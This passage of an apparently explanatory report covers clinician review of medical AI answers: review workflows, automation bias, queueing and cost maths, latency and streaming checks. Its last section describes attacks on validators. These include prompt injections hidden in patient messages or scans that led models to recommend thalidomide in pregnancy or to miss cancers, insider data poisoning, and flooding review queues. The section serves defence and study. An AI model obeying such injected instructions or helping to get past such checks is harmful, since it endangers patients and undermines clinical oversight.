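The threshold formula assumes that a clinician is free to review every flagged answer and catches a known share of the errors. Whether this is true depends on how a service organises the review. It can send clinicians every answer, only answers on high-risk topics, only low-confidence answers, or a share of answers that shrinks as the system builds a good record.

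### Every answer, before release

g-AMIE, a research system from Google, gives patients no medical advice until a doctor approves it. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe the process. A patient first explains the problem in a text chat, where g-AMIE asks questions but offers no diagnosis or treatment. A second model screens each reply and rewrites any that contain personal medical advice. The system then drafts a medical note and a message telling the patient the likely diagnosis and the next steps.

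A primary care doctor reviews the draft note and message on a screen called the clinician cockpit, which the researchers designed after interviewing 10 physicians. The full chat is on the left, the note in the middle and the message on the right. The note has the four parts doctors are used to: the patient's account, measurable findings, the assessment and the plan. The doctor can edit the drafts, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The review takes place after the chat has ended, so the doctor can do it at any convenient time.

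Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement on 60 made-up cases. Actors played each patient once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human clinicians had to withhold advice and draft a note and a message. Experienced doctors then reviewed all the drafts without knowing who had written them, and other doctors rated the results.

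Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation, so a doctor could review five cases in the time three consultations take. But the consultation times came from an earlier study, so this part of the comparison was not randomised.

The reviews did less for quality. The reviewing doctors' edits improved the diagnosis in only 4 of g-AMIE's 60 cases and made it worse in 13. Their edits to the human clinicians' drafts improved 12 of the early-career doctors' cases and 10 of the other group's. One explanation is that g-AMIE's drafts were better to begin with, so edits had less room to improve them and were more likely to make them worse. The reviewers also had no training in the task. g-AMIE ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which has since been superseded, but a better model would probably make this problem worse, because even fewer of its drafts would need changing.

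### A physician watching live

A newer version of AMIE has talked to real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment in Boston. This version did discuss possible diagnoses with the patients, so a physician watched every chat live through a video call on which the patient shared their screen.

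The supervisors were required to stop the chat if there was an immediate risk of harm to the patient or someone else, if the chat caused serious distress, if there was potential clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end it. They never had to, but they added something to the chat on three occasions. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's error in treating a past operation as upcoming.

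With zero stops in 100 chats, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. The patients were also fairly low-risk, because clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. The result supports further supervised trials, but it can't show that supervision is unnecessary.

Live supervision also saves no physician time, because one physician watches one chat. Alan Health, a telehealth platform, uses a slightly looser version for its chatbot Mo. According to Vedadi and colleagues, a general practitioner has to rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes and can edit a reply or take over the conversation. The number of patients Mo can talk to is therefore limited by how many replies its doctors can review in time.

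The Boston study's second check worked less well. Clinicians were supposed to read the chat or its summary before seeing the patient, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they reported having had no chance to do so. Research staff had to store each transcript securely and then email it, and some clinicians disliked preparing for the same patient twice. A service shouldn't count a review as a safeguard unless its software withholds the answer until the review is done.

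### High-risk topics and low-confidence cases

Included Health, a US healthcare company, uses an assistant built on GPT-4 that sorts questions into standard, high-risk and emergency tiers and sends the riskier ones to staff. The company's *A peer-reviewed blueprint for safe, AI-led clinical guidance* reports that the classifier reduced the number of standard-risk questions going straight to staff by 65%. This is the company's own figure, from a pilot with half of its patients in the summer of 2025.

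The 65% fall applies only to standard-risk questions, so total work fell by less. For seven weeks of the pilot, clinicians also read every clinical chat each day, which is a sensible way to start but adds work. They found 96% of the replies accurate. The classifier handled 80% of questions appropriately. If most of the rest were harmless questions sent to staff, the result was some wasted time. Putting a high-risk question in the standard tier is a more serious mistake. Included Health reports that its guardrail failed to trigger in 1.7% of high-risk cases, but that the assistant still gave those patients accurate guidance and directed them to appropriate care.

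Other services refer cases to people when the system can't handle them. ASHABot answers questions from community health workers in India over WhatsApp. According to Vedadi and colleagues, questions the bot can't answer go to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply, and the bot's knowledge base improves over time. This uses little expert time, but it depends on the bot detecting which questions it can't answer.

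Unlike an uncertainty trigger, a topic rule sends every question about a chosen topic, such as chest pain, to a clinician, however confident the model is. Clinicians then have to review many easy questions, so the rule suits only the few topics where an error could be catastrophic.

### A share that shrinks

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot that lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. Doctronic's agreement with Utah follows the same pattern with larger numbers.

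Finding no errors at a given stage only puts an upper limit on the error rate. If physicians find none in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be about 3%. After 500, the limit falls to 0.6%, or about 0.9% if the physicians notice only 70% of errors. Five hundred cases would be far too few for blood thinners but may well be enough for acne creams, because Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that go on the skin, so even a missed error should do limited harm.

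A small random audit detects problems slowly. If a physician checks 10 prescriptions a week and 1% of all prescriptions are wrong, it takes 10 weeks on average for the first wrong one to appear in the sample. The record also applies only to one version of the system, so a company that replaces its generator or adds new drugs should go back to reviewing every prescription for a while.

### How often clinicians notice AI errors

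In the invented service, clinicians catch an assumed 70% of the errors they see. Some measured rates are much lower. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) reports a study in which junior clinicians worked through simulated cases containing medical information from GPT-4o. They detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none. Detection was no better when the stakes were higher.

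Experience and training may reduce *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough scrutiny, but they don't eliminate it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* measured this bias in a trial. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious patients and could choose whether to consult GPT-4o. One group received suggestions without errors, while the other received some with serious errors that the researchers had inserted. About 70% of the physicians consulted the AI. Ashoo gives the average scores as 90% for the group with error-free suggestions and 76% for the other group.

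Everyone in the trial had taken 20 hours of training in AI, and they still showed substantial automation bias. Ashoo concludes that the training made no difference, but the trial can't show that because it had no untrained group for comparison. The bias might have been larger without the training.

Reviewers can also notice that something is wrong with a drafted message to a patient and still not fix it properly. In the g-AMIE study, the reviewing doctors approved 93.3% of the system's messages, with or without edits, but independent physicians judged that the message had not received appropriate edits in 43.3% of cases. Some of these judgements may reflect differences of opinion about what a good message contains. Vedadi and colleagues also found that the reviewers consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up, so the reviewers seem to have been better at spotting false statements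 than at deciding what else the patient needed to know.

None of these experiments reproduces the invented service, in which clinicians know that a validator has objected to the answer. A warning should make errors easier to find, so clinicians might catch 70% of them, but a real service would have to measure its own rate. The table shows how this rate affects the number of errors still released when 320 faulty answers reach clinicians each day. That number includes the 80 errors that the validator misses.

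| Share of errors that clinicians catch | Errors stopped | Errors still released |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 288 | 112 |
| 70% | 224 | 176 |
| 35% | 112 | 288 |
| 15.8% | 51 | 349 |

If clinicians catch 70% of the errors they review, as assumed, the service stops 224 errors a day and still releases 176. Clinicians will have reviewed more than half of those 176. They may also introduce new errors. If they make 1% of the 960 correct answers in the queue wrong, that adds about 10 errors a day.

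### What to show the reviewer

The way the screen presents the AI's reasoning can change how often doctors accept its mistakes. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with scans and a short description. Some worked alone, while the others saw advice from GPT-4, a model since superseded, in one of three formats.

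| What the radiologist saw | How often GPT-4's first choice was right | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis | Gain in accuracy over working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 25–31% | 5.0 points |
| Five possible diagnoses in order, each with a short reason | 65% | 63–80% | 2.5 points |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% | 12.2 points |

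Only the last gain was statistically significant. The list of five did the most harm when GPT-4 was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete, so the reader stops thinking of other possibilities. Doctors, however, are taught to make such lists to keep an open mind.

Spitzer and colleagues think step-by-step reasoning worked best because it helped radiologists judge whether the advice was right. The figures only partly support this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step. The format's advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for GPT-4's accuracy, but disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases that GPT-4 got right in all three formats or wrong in all three.

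Explanations did even worse in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a trial with 111 medical students. Misleading explanations reduced the students' accuracy, and correct ones did not improve it significantly compared with no explanation. Novices are probably easier to mislead than experienced doctors, but the result still suggests caution about displaying the validator's reasons. In the invented service, 75% of flags are false alarms, and each false alarm would come with a plausible argument for changing a correct answer.

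Showing a score seems safer. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training assessed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was much like a validator's score, because it averaged the verdicts of three models from different families. The physicians who saw it scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

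The trial gave physicians both pieces of information together, so the light may account for only part of the benefit. A green light could also do harm if all three models make the same error as the generator, by encouraging the physician to trust a wrong answer.

It also matters when the clinician sees the AI's suggestion. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which early suggestions improved diagnosis, while suggestions that came after doctors had formed their own ideas made little difference. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* discusses a 2026 study of skin diagnosis in which clinicians deferred more to the AI if they saw its suggestion first. Advice has more influence when it is seen early, which helps if it is right and hurts if it is wrong. For the most dangerous topics, a service could ask the clinician to write down a decision before seeing the draft, though this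 takes longer.

For most flagged answers, the best display is probably the draft with the disputed claim marked, next to the exact passage from the evidence source and the relevant patient facts. In the apixaban case, the pharmacist would see the sentence that calls ibuprofen safe, the drug reference's warning, and the woman's list of medicines. Ashoo divides verification into three checks: that the source contains what the AI attributes to it, that the AI interpreted the source correctly, and that the conclusion follows and suits the patient. This display makes the first check almost instant, leaving the clinician more time for the other two.

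The note should also be short. g-AMIE's notes were much longer than the human clinicians' and took slightly longer to review. *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (Stutz and Harris, 2025) adds that many edits only shortened the text and that reviewers found the work mentally demanding. A doctor who spends the four minutes cutting sentences has less time to look for errors.

### Why queues grow before reviewers run out of hours

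The invented service flags 1,280 answers a day. At an average of 4 minutes each, they take about 85 hours to review. Twelve reviewers working 8 hours have 96 hours between them, so they are busy 89% of the time. Queues can still form, because answers arrive at irregular intervals and some take longer to review than others. The time reviewers spend idle when few answers arrive can't be saved for when many arrive together. They can shorten a queue only in their spare time, and they have less of it the closer they are to fully busy.

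For one reviewer, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before a review starts:

$$W = s \times \frac{u}{1-u}$$

Here $s$ is the average review time and $u$ is the share of time that the reviewer is busy. The formula assumes that answers arrive at random and that review times vary widely. If reviews average 4 minutes, the wait is 4 minutes when the reviewer is busy half the time, 36 minutes at 90% and 76 minutes at 95%.

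The average wait would be 32 minutes if each of the 12 reviewers had a separate queue, but it is about 2 minutes if they all take the next answer from a shared queue, because an answer then waits only when all 12 are busy. A service that splits its queue by specialty loses some of this benefit, but its answers go to reviewers who know the subject better.

Even a shared queue becomes fragile near full use. The next table keeps the 1,280 flags and changes the number of reviewers.

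| Reviewers on duty | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 76% | 18 seconds |
| 13 | 82% | 41 seconds |
| 12 | 89% | 1.8 minutes |
| 11 | 97% | 11 minutes |
| 10 | Over 100% | The queue grows all day |

If one reviewer is absent, the wait is about six times as long. If two are absent, the others finish 1,200 answers and leave 80 for the next day. Even all twelve reviewers fall behind if each loses an hour to breaks and handovers, because that leaves 84 hours for 85 hours of work.

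These averages assume a steady flow of questions during an eight-hour day. If half of the flags (640 answers) arrive in the first three hours, the team reviews 540 of them in that time, and a patient whose answer joins the queue at the end of the third hour waits about 33 minutes. If questions arrive around the clock, the service also needs reviewers at night. Three shifts of four reviewers would give an average wait of about 7 minutes. Reviewing the most urgent answers first helps the patients who most need a quick reply, but makes everyone else wait longer.

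### When more review makes a service less safe

Reviewers who fall behind can hurry, which removes the queue but may cost accuracy. They may also tire. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled a reviewer whose reliability falls with the number of cases already reviewed. The chance of catching a dangerous case is

$$r = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\, n - C)\bigr)$$

where $n$ is the number of reviews so far and $C$ is the number that the reviewer can do before tiring. With $C$ = 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th review, 60% at the 45th and only 20% from the 65th onwards.

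Turan applied this to 125 actions that an AI coding agent might take, such as deleting files. Of these actions, 83 needed approval or blocking. A program scored the risk of each action and sent those above a threshold to the reviewer. Sending more actions helped up to a point, because the program would otherwise have let dangerous ones through. Beyond that, it did harm, because the tired reviewer approved more dangerous actions than the extra reviews caught.

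| Reviews before tiring | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when the reviewer saw everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This was a simulation with no real reviewers. As Turan states, the pattern follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. The simulated reviewers also start out perfect, never rest and see deliberately difficult cases. The percentages therefore don't apply to a clinic, where breaks and shorter shifts could prevent much of the decline. The simulation does show that a service can't assume a stricter threshold is safer without checking how its reviewers perform late in a shift.

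In the invented service, a small drop in the reviewers' catch rate could cancel the benefit of reviewing more answers. Suppose the service also sends clinicians the 872 low-scoring answers that looked worth reviewing at a catch rate of 70%. The queue would grow to 2,152 answers, which would take 143 hours to review at 4 minutes each. If the same 12 reviewers tried to finish in their 96 hours, they would have 2.7 minutes per answer. They would see 360 errors instead of 320, but if rushing and fatigue lowered their catch rate below 62%, they would stop fewer than the 224 they stopped before. An attacker could cause this deliberately by flooding the queue.

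## Budgeting delay, computing and staff time

At $8 a review, the invented service spends $10,240 a day on its 1,280 flagged answers. The average cost of one answer is

$$C = G + V + fR$$

where $G$ is the price of generating it, $V$ the price of validating it, $f$ the chance of a flag and $R$ the cost of a review. Suppose the generator costs 2 cents an answer and the validator 3 cents (both prices are invented). With 12.8% of answers flagged, the average answer costs $1.07, and 95% of that pays for clinicians.

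At these prices, a cheaper validator can cost more overall if it raises more false alarms. Each day, halving the validator's price saves $150, while lowering its false-alarm rate from 10% to 9% removes 96 reviews and saves $768. The service could therefore pay up to 7.7 cents more per answer for that improvement. Computing would cost more than review only if the service flagged fewer than about 0.6% of its answers or spent more than a dollar per answer on computing.

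Delay depends on the order of the checks. If the generator takes $T_G$ seconds and the checks take $T_1$ to $T_k$, then

$$T_{\text{sequence}} = T_G + T_1 + \dots + T_k \qquad T_{\text{parallel}} = T_G + \max(T_1, \dots, T_k)$$

Suppose the generator takes 10 seconds, a drug-database lookup takes 1, a claim check takes 6 and a panel of models takes 8. The answer is ready after 25 seconds if the checks run in sequence and after 18 if they run in parallel. Running them in parallel uses more computing, because all three checks run even when the lookup alone would have flagged the answer.

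A validator that makes several calls at once has to wait for the slowest one. If each call has a 5% chance of being unusually slow and the validator makes 14, at least one will be slow for 51% of answers. The service can set a time limit and flag any answer whose check runs over, but clinicians then have more answers to review.

A flagged answer also waits an average of 1.8 minutes for a clinician when there are 12 reviewers, and the review takes another 4 minutes. The average delay over all answers is about a minute, but about 87% of people get their answer in 18 seconds and the rest wait about six minutes.

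### Extra model calls

Methods for checking an answer differ widely in how many extra calls they make. The table is based on an answer with 14 claims, the average number MedScore extracted.

| Method | Extra work for one answer | Can the calls run at the same time? |
|---|---|---|
| One-word verdict | 1 call | There is only one |
| Claim-by-claim check | 1 call to split the answer, then 14, or 28 if each claim needs two questions | Yes, after the split |
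| Repeated sampling | About 10 more answers, plus calls to group them | Yes, and they can start before the draft is finished |
| Panel of models | 3 to 10 calls | Yes |
| Agent-based evaluation | 3 to 10 times the cost of simple scoring | Only partly, if the agents respond to each other |

Agent-based evaluation divides the judgement among several specialised components, which costs more but does not always produce a better verdict. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025), models scored summaries of patient records. A single model, o3-mini, agreed with clinicians better than a group of models that discussed each summary (0.818 against 0.768, where 1 is perfect agreement). In one case, two agents in the group gave a summary full marks for organisation and the third accepted their consensus, while the single model noticed that an event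 was in the wrong place. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of programs that check citations, likewise found that agentic versions cost two to five times more without a proportional gain.

Panels of AI judges can often be smaller. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026) used ten models to judge whether hospital discharge summaries contained key facts. A cheaper panel of three also met the study's standard for being no worse than a single physician.

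*When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) puts the overhead of semantic entropy, which relies on repeated sampling, at five to ten times the normal computing. It also describes a shortcut in which a small program estimates semantic entropy from the model's internal values during a single run, but a hospital that rents its model from a provider usually can't see those values.

A one-word verdict can be slow if the validator also writes an explanation. The guard model in *Protect* (2025) outputs its verdict first, so the system can release or block the text while the model is still writing the explanation. But the model then can't use the explanation to reach its verdict. This may matter for difficult medical judgements, since reasoning models agreed best with clinicians in the study by Croxford and colleagues.

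### Measured times and prices

There seems to be no published measurement of the delay and price of a complete medical pipeline, from the question through the validator and the clinician to the answer's release. Measurements exist for single steps. *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes* timed a model on the simple task of reading a hospital admission note and deciding whether the patient had been in a long-term care facility. Ryan and colleagues timed the fact-check of the isotretinoin answer.

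| Task | Model | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Score a summary of a patient's records (Croxford and colleagues) | 22 seconds, $0.05 | 10 minutes |
| Fact-check one answer with GPT-4o (Ryan and colleagues) | 42 seconds | 18 minutes |
| Fact-check the same answer with OpenBioLLM-70B (Ryan and colleagues) | 33 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Find a care-facility stay in a note (*Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes*) | 4–6 seconds, $0.03 | 2.5 minutes, $0.63–0.83 |

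OpenBioLLM-70B took 33 minutes, but it ran on one rented graphics processor, which is little hardware for a model of that size, so the time probably reflects the hardware as much as the model. A hospital that runs its own validator to keep patient data in-house should first time it on its own machines.

The best recent cost figure for claim-by-claim checking comes from Masimov and colleagues, whose pipeline cost $0.0165 a run in 2026, including corrections. A live service would pay somewhat more, because the study spread the cost of each generated answer over four retrieval setups. The checking used a small model priced at about a twentieth of the model that wrote the answers.

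At that price, running the whole check three times is an attractive option. In the study, a single run flagged 36–41% of the confirmed hallucinations, while three runs together flagged 71–80%. Both ranges are probably too high, because the researchers could count only hallucinations that some run had flagged. The gain from repeating the check may also be overstated. Each run apparently started from a newly written answer, so a run may have failed to flag some hallucinations only because its answer did not contain them.

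Every extra run can also cause new false alarms, and one $8 review costs as much as about 485 runs. If checking three times raised the hypothetical service's false-alarm rate from 10% to 15%, the extra computing would cost $330 a day and the extra reviews would cost $3,840 a day.

### Spending more on doubtful answers

A service can save money by running expensive checks only where a cheap score suggests trouble. CHECK's exam test, with its twelve further runs on the riskiest 40% of questions, shows how much this saves. If a share $q$ of questions gets $k$ further runs, the average number of runs is

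$$N = 1 + qk$$

With $q$ = 0.4 and $k$ = 12, the average is 5.8 runs per question, compared with 12 if every question got twelve runs. The twelve runs can happen at the same time, so a risky question takes roughly twice as long as a safe one, plus scoring time.

At the invented price of 2 cents a run, the extra runs cost $96 per 1,000 questions. They raise accuracy from 90.9% to 92.1%, which is about 12 corrected answers at $8 each. If clinicians instead reviewed the same 400 risky answers, 15% of which were wrong, and caught 70% of the errors, they would correct 42 answers for $3,200, or $76 each. Extra computing is much cheaper per correction but leaves most of the errors in place. It therefore makes sense to rerun the doubtful questions first and send clinicians the ones that are still doubtful.

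The figure of 5.8 runs excludes the computing needed to find the risky questions. CHECK's classifier needs several other models to read each answer, which takes less computing than having them write one but still adds to the total. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues rate the cost of the selective method only as "medium", the same as for a single run with step-by-step reasoning. Their comparison has no result for twelve runs on every question, so it can't show whether using fewer runs reduced accuracy. The method took the most common answer letter, whereas free-text answers would first need to be grouped by meaning.

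Another way to be selective is to put a small, fast validator in front of a large one. Broyde and Joshi (2026) tested this in *Multi-Tier Edge Triage* on 1,000 texts for a clinical assistant, half of which broke a rule about private data, reading level, diagnosis or criticism of the clinic. A small classifier on the assistant's own server took 39 milliseconds per text, and a language model in the cloud took 569. The classifier passed texts it scored as clearly acceptable, blocked those it scored as clear violations, and sent the rest, 1.9–6.2% of the total, to the cloud model. If those timings held in use, the average check would take 50 to 74 milliseconds.

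Accuracy was 99.4–99.7% for the combination, 98.9% for the classifier alone and 99.2% for the cloud model alone. A simpler rule, which sent the cloud model everything the classifier flagged, reached only 98.4%. Under this rule, the cloud model cleared seven violations that the classifier had caught and was not sent the nine that the classifier had missed. A second check that can only overturn flags can therefore make a system less accurate.

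The texts were mostly artificial and the test ran offline. More importantly, the rules had little to do with whether medical advice was true, and a small classifier without a drug reference would probably do much worse at judging that. Some checks don't need a language model. In another of Broyde and Joshi's tests, fixed text patterns detected patient identifiers with 98.5% accuracy in 0.05 milliseconds. The cloud model reached 99.6% but took about a second.

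### Streaming an answer or checking it first

Most chatbots stream their answers, which means they show each word as the model produces it. A validator that judges the whole answer can't start until the model has finished, so a service that wants to check the whole answer before the patient reads any of it can't stream it.

People wait longer for the first words without streaming. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) tested a general chat tool and found a median wait for the first words of 0.55 to 2.04 seconds with streaming and 1.29 to 3.09 seconds without. The slowest 5% of replies took more than 36 to 53 seconds to finish, depending on the setup.

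One compromise is to release an answer sentence by sentence. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, hold each sentence in a buffer while a small model checks it and the generator writes the next one. They calculated the added delay for an average answer of 160 tokens in 16 pieces, with 36 milliseconds per check:

| When the check runs | Added delay |
|---|---|
| Once, after the whole answer | 36 milliseconds |
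| After each piece, while the generator waits | 576 milliseconds |
| After each piece, while the generator continues | 36 milliseconds at up to 160 tokens a second |

In the last arrangement, the generator takes longer to produce each piece of text than the validator takes to check it, so only the final check adds to the wait. At 320 tokens a second, the generator produces text faster than the validator can check it, and the added delay rises to about 103 milliseconds.

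SentGuard looks for harmful content, which is quicker than checking medical facts. Suppose the generator writes a sentence every half second and a check against the drug reference takes 5 seconds. If the validator handles one sentence at a time, the last of eight sentences appears after 40.5 seconds. If it can check several at once, the last one appears after 9 seconds and the first after 5.5.

Releasing sentences early is riskier in medicine because a later sentence can change the meaning of an earlier one. The patient who asked about isotretinoin, for example, would have read the advice to wait for a positive pregnancy test when the generator had not yet written the advice to stop at once. Sentence-by-sentence release suits general explanations better than instructions about doses or stopping a drug.

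### Slow reasoning in the background

Spoken conversation leaves even less time. *When Patients Cut In* (2026), a safety test of clinical voice agents, treats about one second as the practical limit on the wait for a model's first token. It switches off the models' step-by-step reasoning to keep that wait short, and converting speech to text and back adds more delay. None of the medical fact-checks timed above would finish in that time.

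The video version of Google's AMIE separates conversation from reasoning because deep reasoning takes time and pauses erode patients' trust (Palepu and Schaekermann, 2026, *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*). *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's three parts. The Talker speaks to the patient. The Planner updates the possible diagnoses and the next questions to ask, at most once every 10 seconds. The Perception agent records signs such as a cough or a wince. The Talker uses the latest notes from the other two without waiting for new ones.

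This system takes an average of 2.6 seconds to reply, down from 21.4 in an earlier design that ran its agents in sequence. In simulated consultations, the full system earned 87% of the available points, compared with 71% for the Talker alone. After the consultation, when no patient is waiting for a reply, the system writes several drafts of its diagnosis and treatment plan and combines them.

The Planner's notes can be out of date by the time the Talker uses them. None of the three agents checks a sentence before the patient hears it, so background reasoning can improve the next reply but can't retract a wrong one. g-AMIE avoids this problem by withholding all advice until a doctor has approved it. Paperwork allows even more time, since a discharge summary can usually wait a few minutes. Grolleau and colleagues wrote discharge summaries in several steps, ending with a check for unsupported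 claims, and the share of key facts that GPT-4o included rose from 48% to 65%. The process cost more and took longer.

### When waiting harms the patient

The rule for when to review an answer can include the harm from waiting. If the wait costs the patient an expected amount $H$, review is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{R + H}{cE}$$

Suppose each minute of waiting does $1 of expected harm. The usual 5.8 minutes then raise the invented service's threshold, the chance of error above which review is worthwhile, from 1.1% to 2.0%. At the end of the busy morning period, when the wait and the review together take about 37 minutes, the threshold is 6.4%. An attacker who lengthens the queue therefore makes review less worthwhile for everyone in it.

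For a sore knee, a few minutes' delay does no harm unless the woman takes the ibuprofen while she waits. The isotretinoin case is more urgent because the patient needs to stop the drug at once. If she asked in the evening and the service had no reviewers at night, flagging the answer would delay that advice until morning, and she might have taken another capsule by then.

For such questions, a service can send a short message that clinicians wrote in advance and hold the full answer for review. Sending the message requires only a program that recognises the topic, without a generator or validator, so it can arrive almost at once. The message has to be safe for everyone who might receive it. "Stop taking it now and call your doctor" suits someone on isotretinoin who might be pregnant, but it could be dangerous for someone on apixaban, because stopping a blood thinner suddenly raises the risk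 of a clot.

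## Protecting the validator and the evidence it relies on

So far, the invented service's validator has had to catch only accidental errors. An attacker trying to get past it would look for the kinds of error it misses and cause more of them. The attacker might want a false pass, where the validator releases a faulty answer, or a false flag, where it holds a sound one. Another aim might be to slow the service down or make it more expensive to run.

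| Who might attack | What they can probably reach | What they would want |
|---|---|---|
| Promoter of a product | Papers, web pages and trial records that the pipeline may retrieve | A false pass for advice that favours the product, or a false flag on advice that favours a rival |
| Patient seeking a drug | Their own messages, images and uploaded documents | A false pass for the prescription |
| Fraudster | Patient accounts and imported records | A false pass for treatment that someone can bill for |
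| Insider | Patient records, and perhaps the evidence source or training data | Any of these, depending on the motive |
| Extortionist | A stolen staff account or a supplier's system | Delay and cost until the service pays |

Few of these people need access to the model itself. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) point out that an attacker only has to change what reaches the model, which a malicious browser extension could do. Scans also arrive from outside clinics, sometimes on a disc. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) consider insiders the most feasible route for poisoning. Radiology technicians, pathology staff and people who maintain patient records can add false data during their normal work.

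A user can run up costs even more easily. A claim-by-claim validator makes at least one call per claim, so provoking very long answers makes every check expensive. Goh and colleagues recommend limiting the number of requests from each internet address. A service can also hold any answer with unusually many claims.

None of the studies below documents a real attack on a medical validator. Abtahi and colleagues describe eight attack scenarios, including staged patient visits that feed false histories into medical records, but they label all eight as projections. The lack of reports is weak reassurance, because few validators are in routine use and a hospital could easily mistake a successful attack for an ordinary error. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that poisoning would commonly go unnoticed for 6 to 12 months. The success rates that follow all come from laboratory tests.

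### Hidden instructions that both models read

A validator may need the patient's message, a hospital letter or a scan to judge a draft. An attacker could cause a shared error by hiding an instruction in one of these that misleads both the validator and the model that wrote the draft.

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, measured how easily such instructions mislead a generator. They simulated conversations between a patient and three small commercial models in 12 clinical scenarios. Each model went through each scenario three times with a hidden instruction in the patient's request for treatment and three times without one, for a total of 216 conversations. The models recommended the unsafe treatment in 102 of 108 conversations with the instruction (94.4%) and 4 of 108 without it. In 75 of the 108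 conversations with the instruction, the unsafe recommendation persisted to the last turn.

The treatments ranged from red ginseng for diabetes to thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy. Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide all three times, while the other two models recommended it every time. (The paper gives a success rate of 91.7% for its most dangerous scenarios. Its own list of scenarios and refusals implies 42 of 45, or 93.3%, so it seems to have swapped the figures for its two highest levels of harm.)

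In October 2025 the same researchers tried the thalidomide scenario on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Simulated malicious code in the patient's browser changed the message before it reached the model. The models recommended thalidomide in 14 of 15 runs, and never did so when the message was unaltered. Five runs per model is a small sample and newer models have replaced all three, but these stronger models were still vulnerable.

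Both experiments tested generators without a validator. A validator with a drug reference should easily catch a recommendation of thalidomide in pregnancy, as long as the altered message doesn't also mislead the validator. A recommendation of red ginseng for diabetes would be harder to catch, because the reference may not cover it.

Clusmann and colleagues tested something close to a validator. They took images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including CT scans, endoscopy pictures and photographs of melanomas, and asked four models to describe them. The attacks added an instruction, in the text or in an image, to report that the organ looked healthy. Some instructions were too faint or small for a person to notice easily. GPT-4o missed 22% of the cancers without an instruction and 89% with one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's miss rate rose from 17% to 57%.

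The researchers then added a supervisor, a second copy of the same model that received the image and the first answer, looked for malicious content, and either repeated the answer or wrote its own. This did not help Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. The one clear improvement came from a prompt that demanded ethical behaviour, which lowered the attack's success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%. These models are old, and the supervisor was an especially weak design for a validator because it used the same model and image, with no independent evidence. The result is a good reason to avoid that design, but it is only weak evidence about validators in general.

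The harm an injected instruction does also depends on where it is placed. Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) built *MPIB*, a benchmark of 9,697 items, of which 1,226 are attacks and the rest are harmless or ambiguous questions. An attack either alters the user's question or plants a false document among the retrieved ones. They ran 13 models on 131 of the attacks and had another model grade the harm. Without a defence, altered questions led to serious harm in 64% to 99% of cases, depending on the model, while planted documents did so in 2% to 64%. The medical models mostly did worse than the general ones, so a builder shouldn't assume that a medical model makes a safer validator.

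These percentages are probably too high, because the benchmark counts every unreadable verdict from the grading model as unsafe, and more than a quarter of the verdicts were unreadable. All 13 models were also open, and many were from 2024 or earlier. The benchmark includes several defences of the generator's input but no validator that checks the finished answer.

### Limiting what the validator reads

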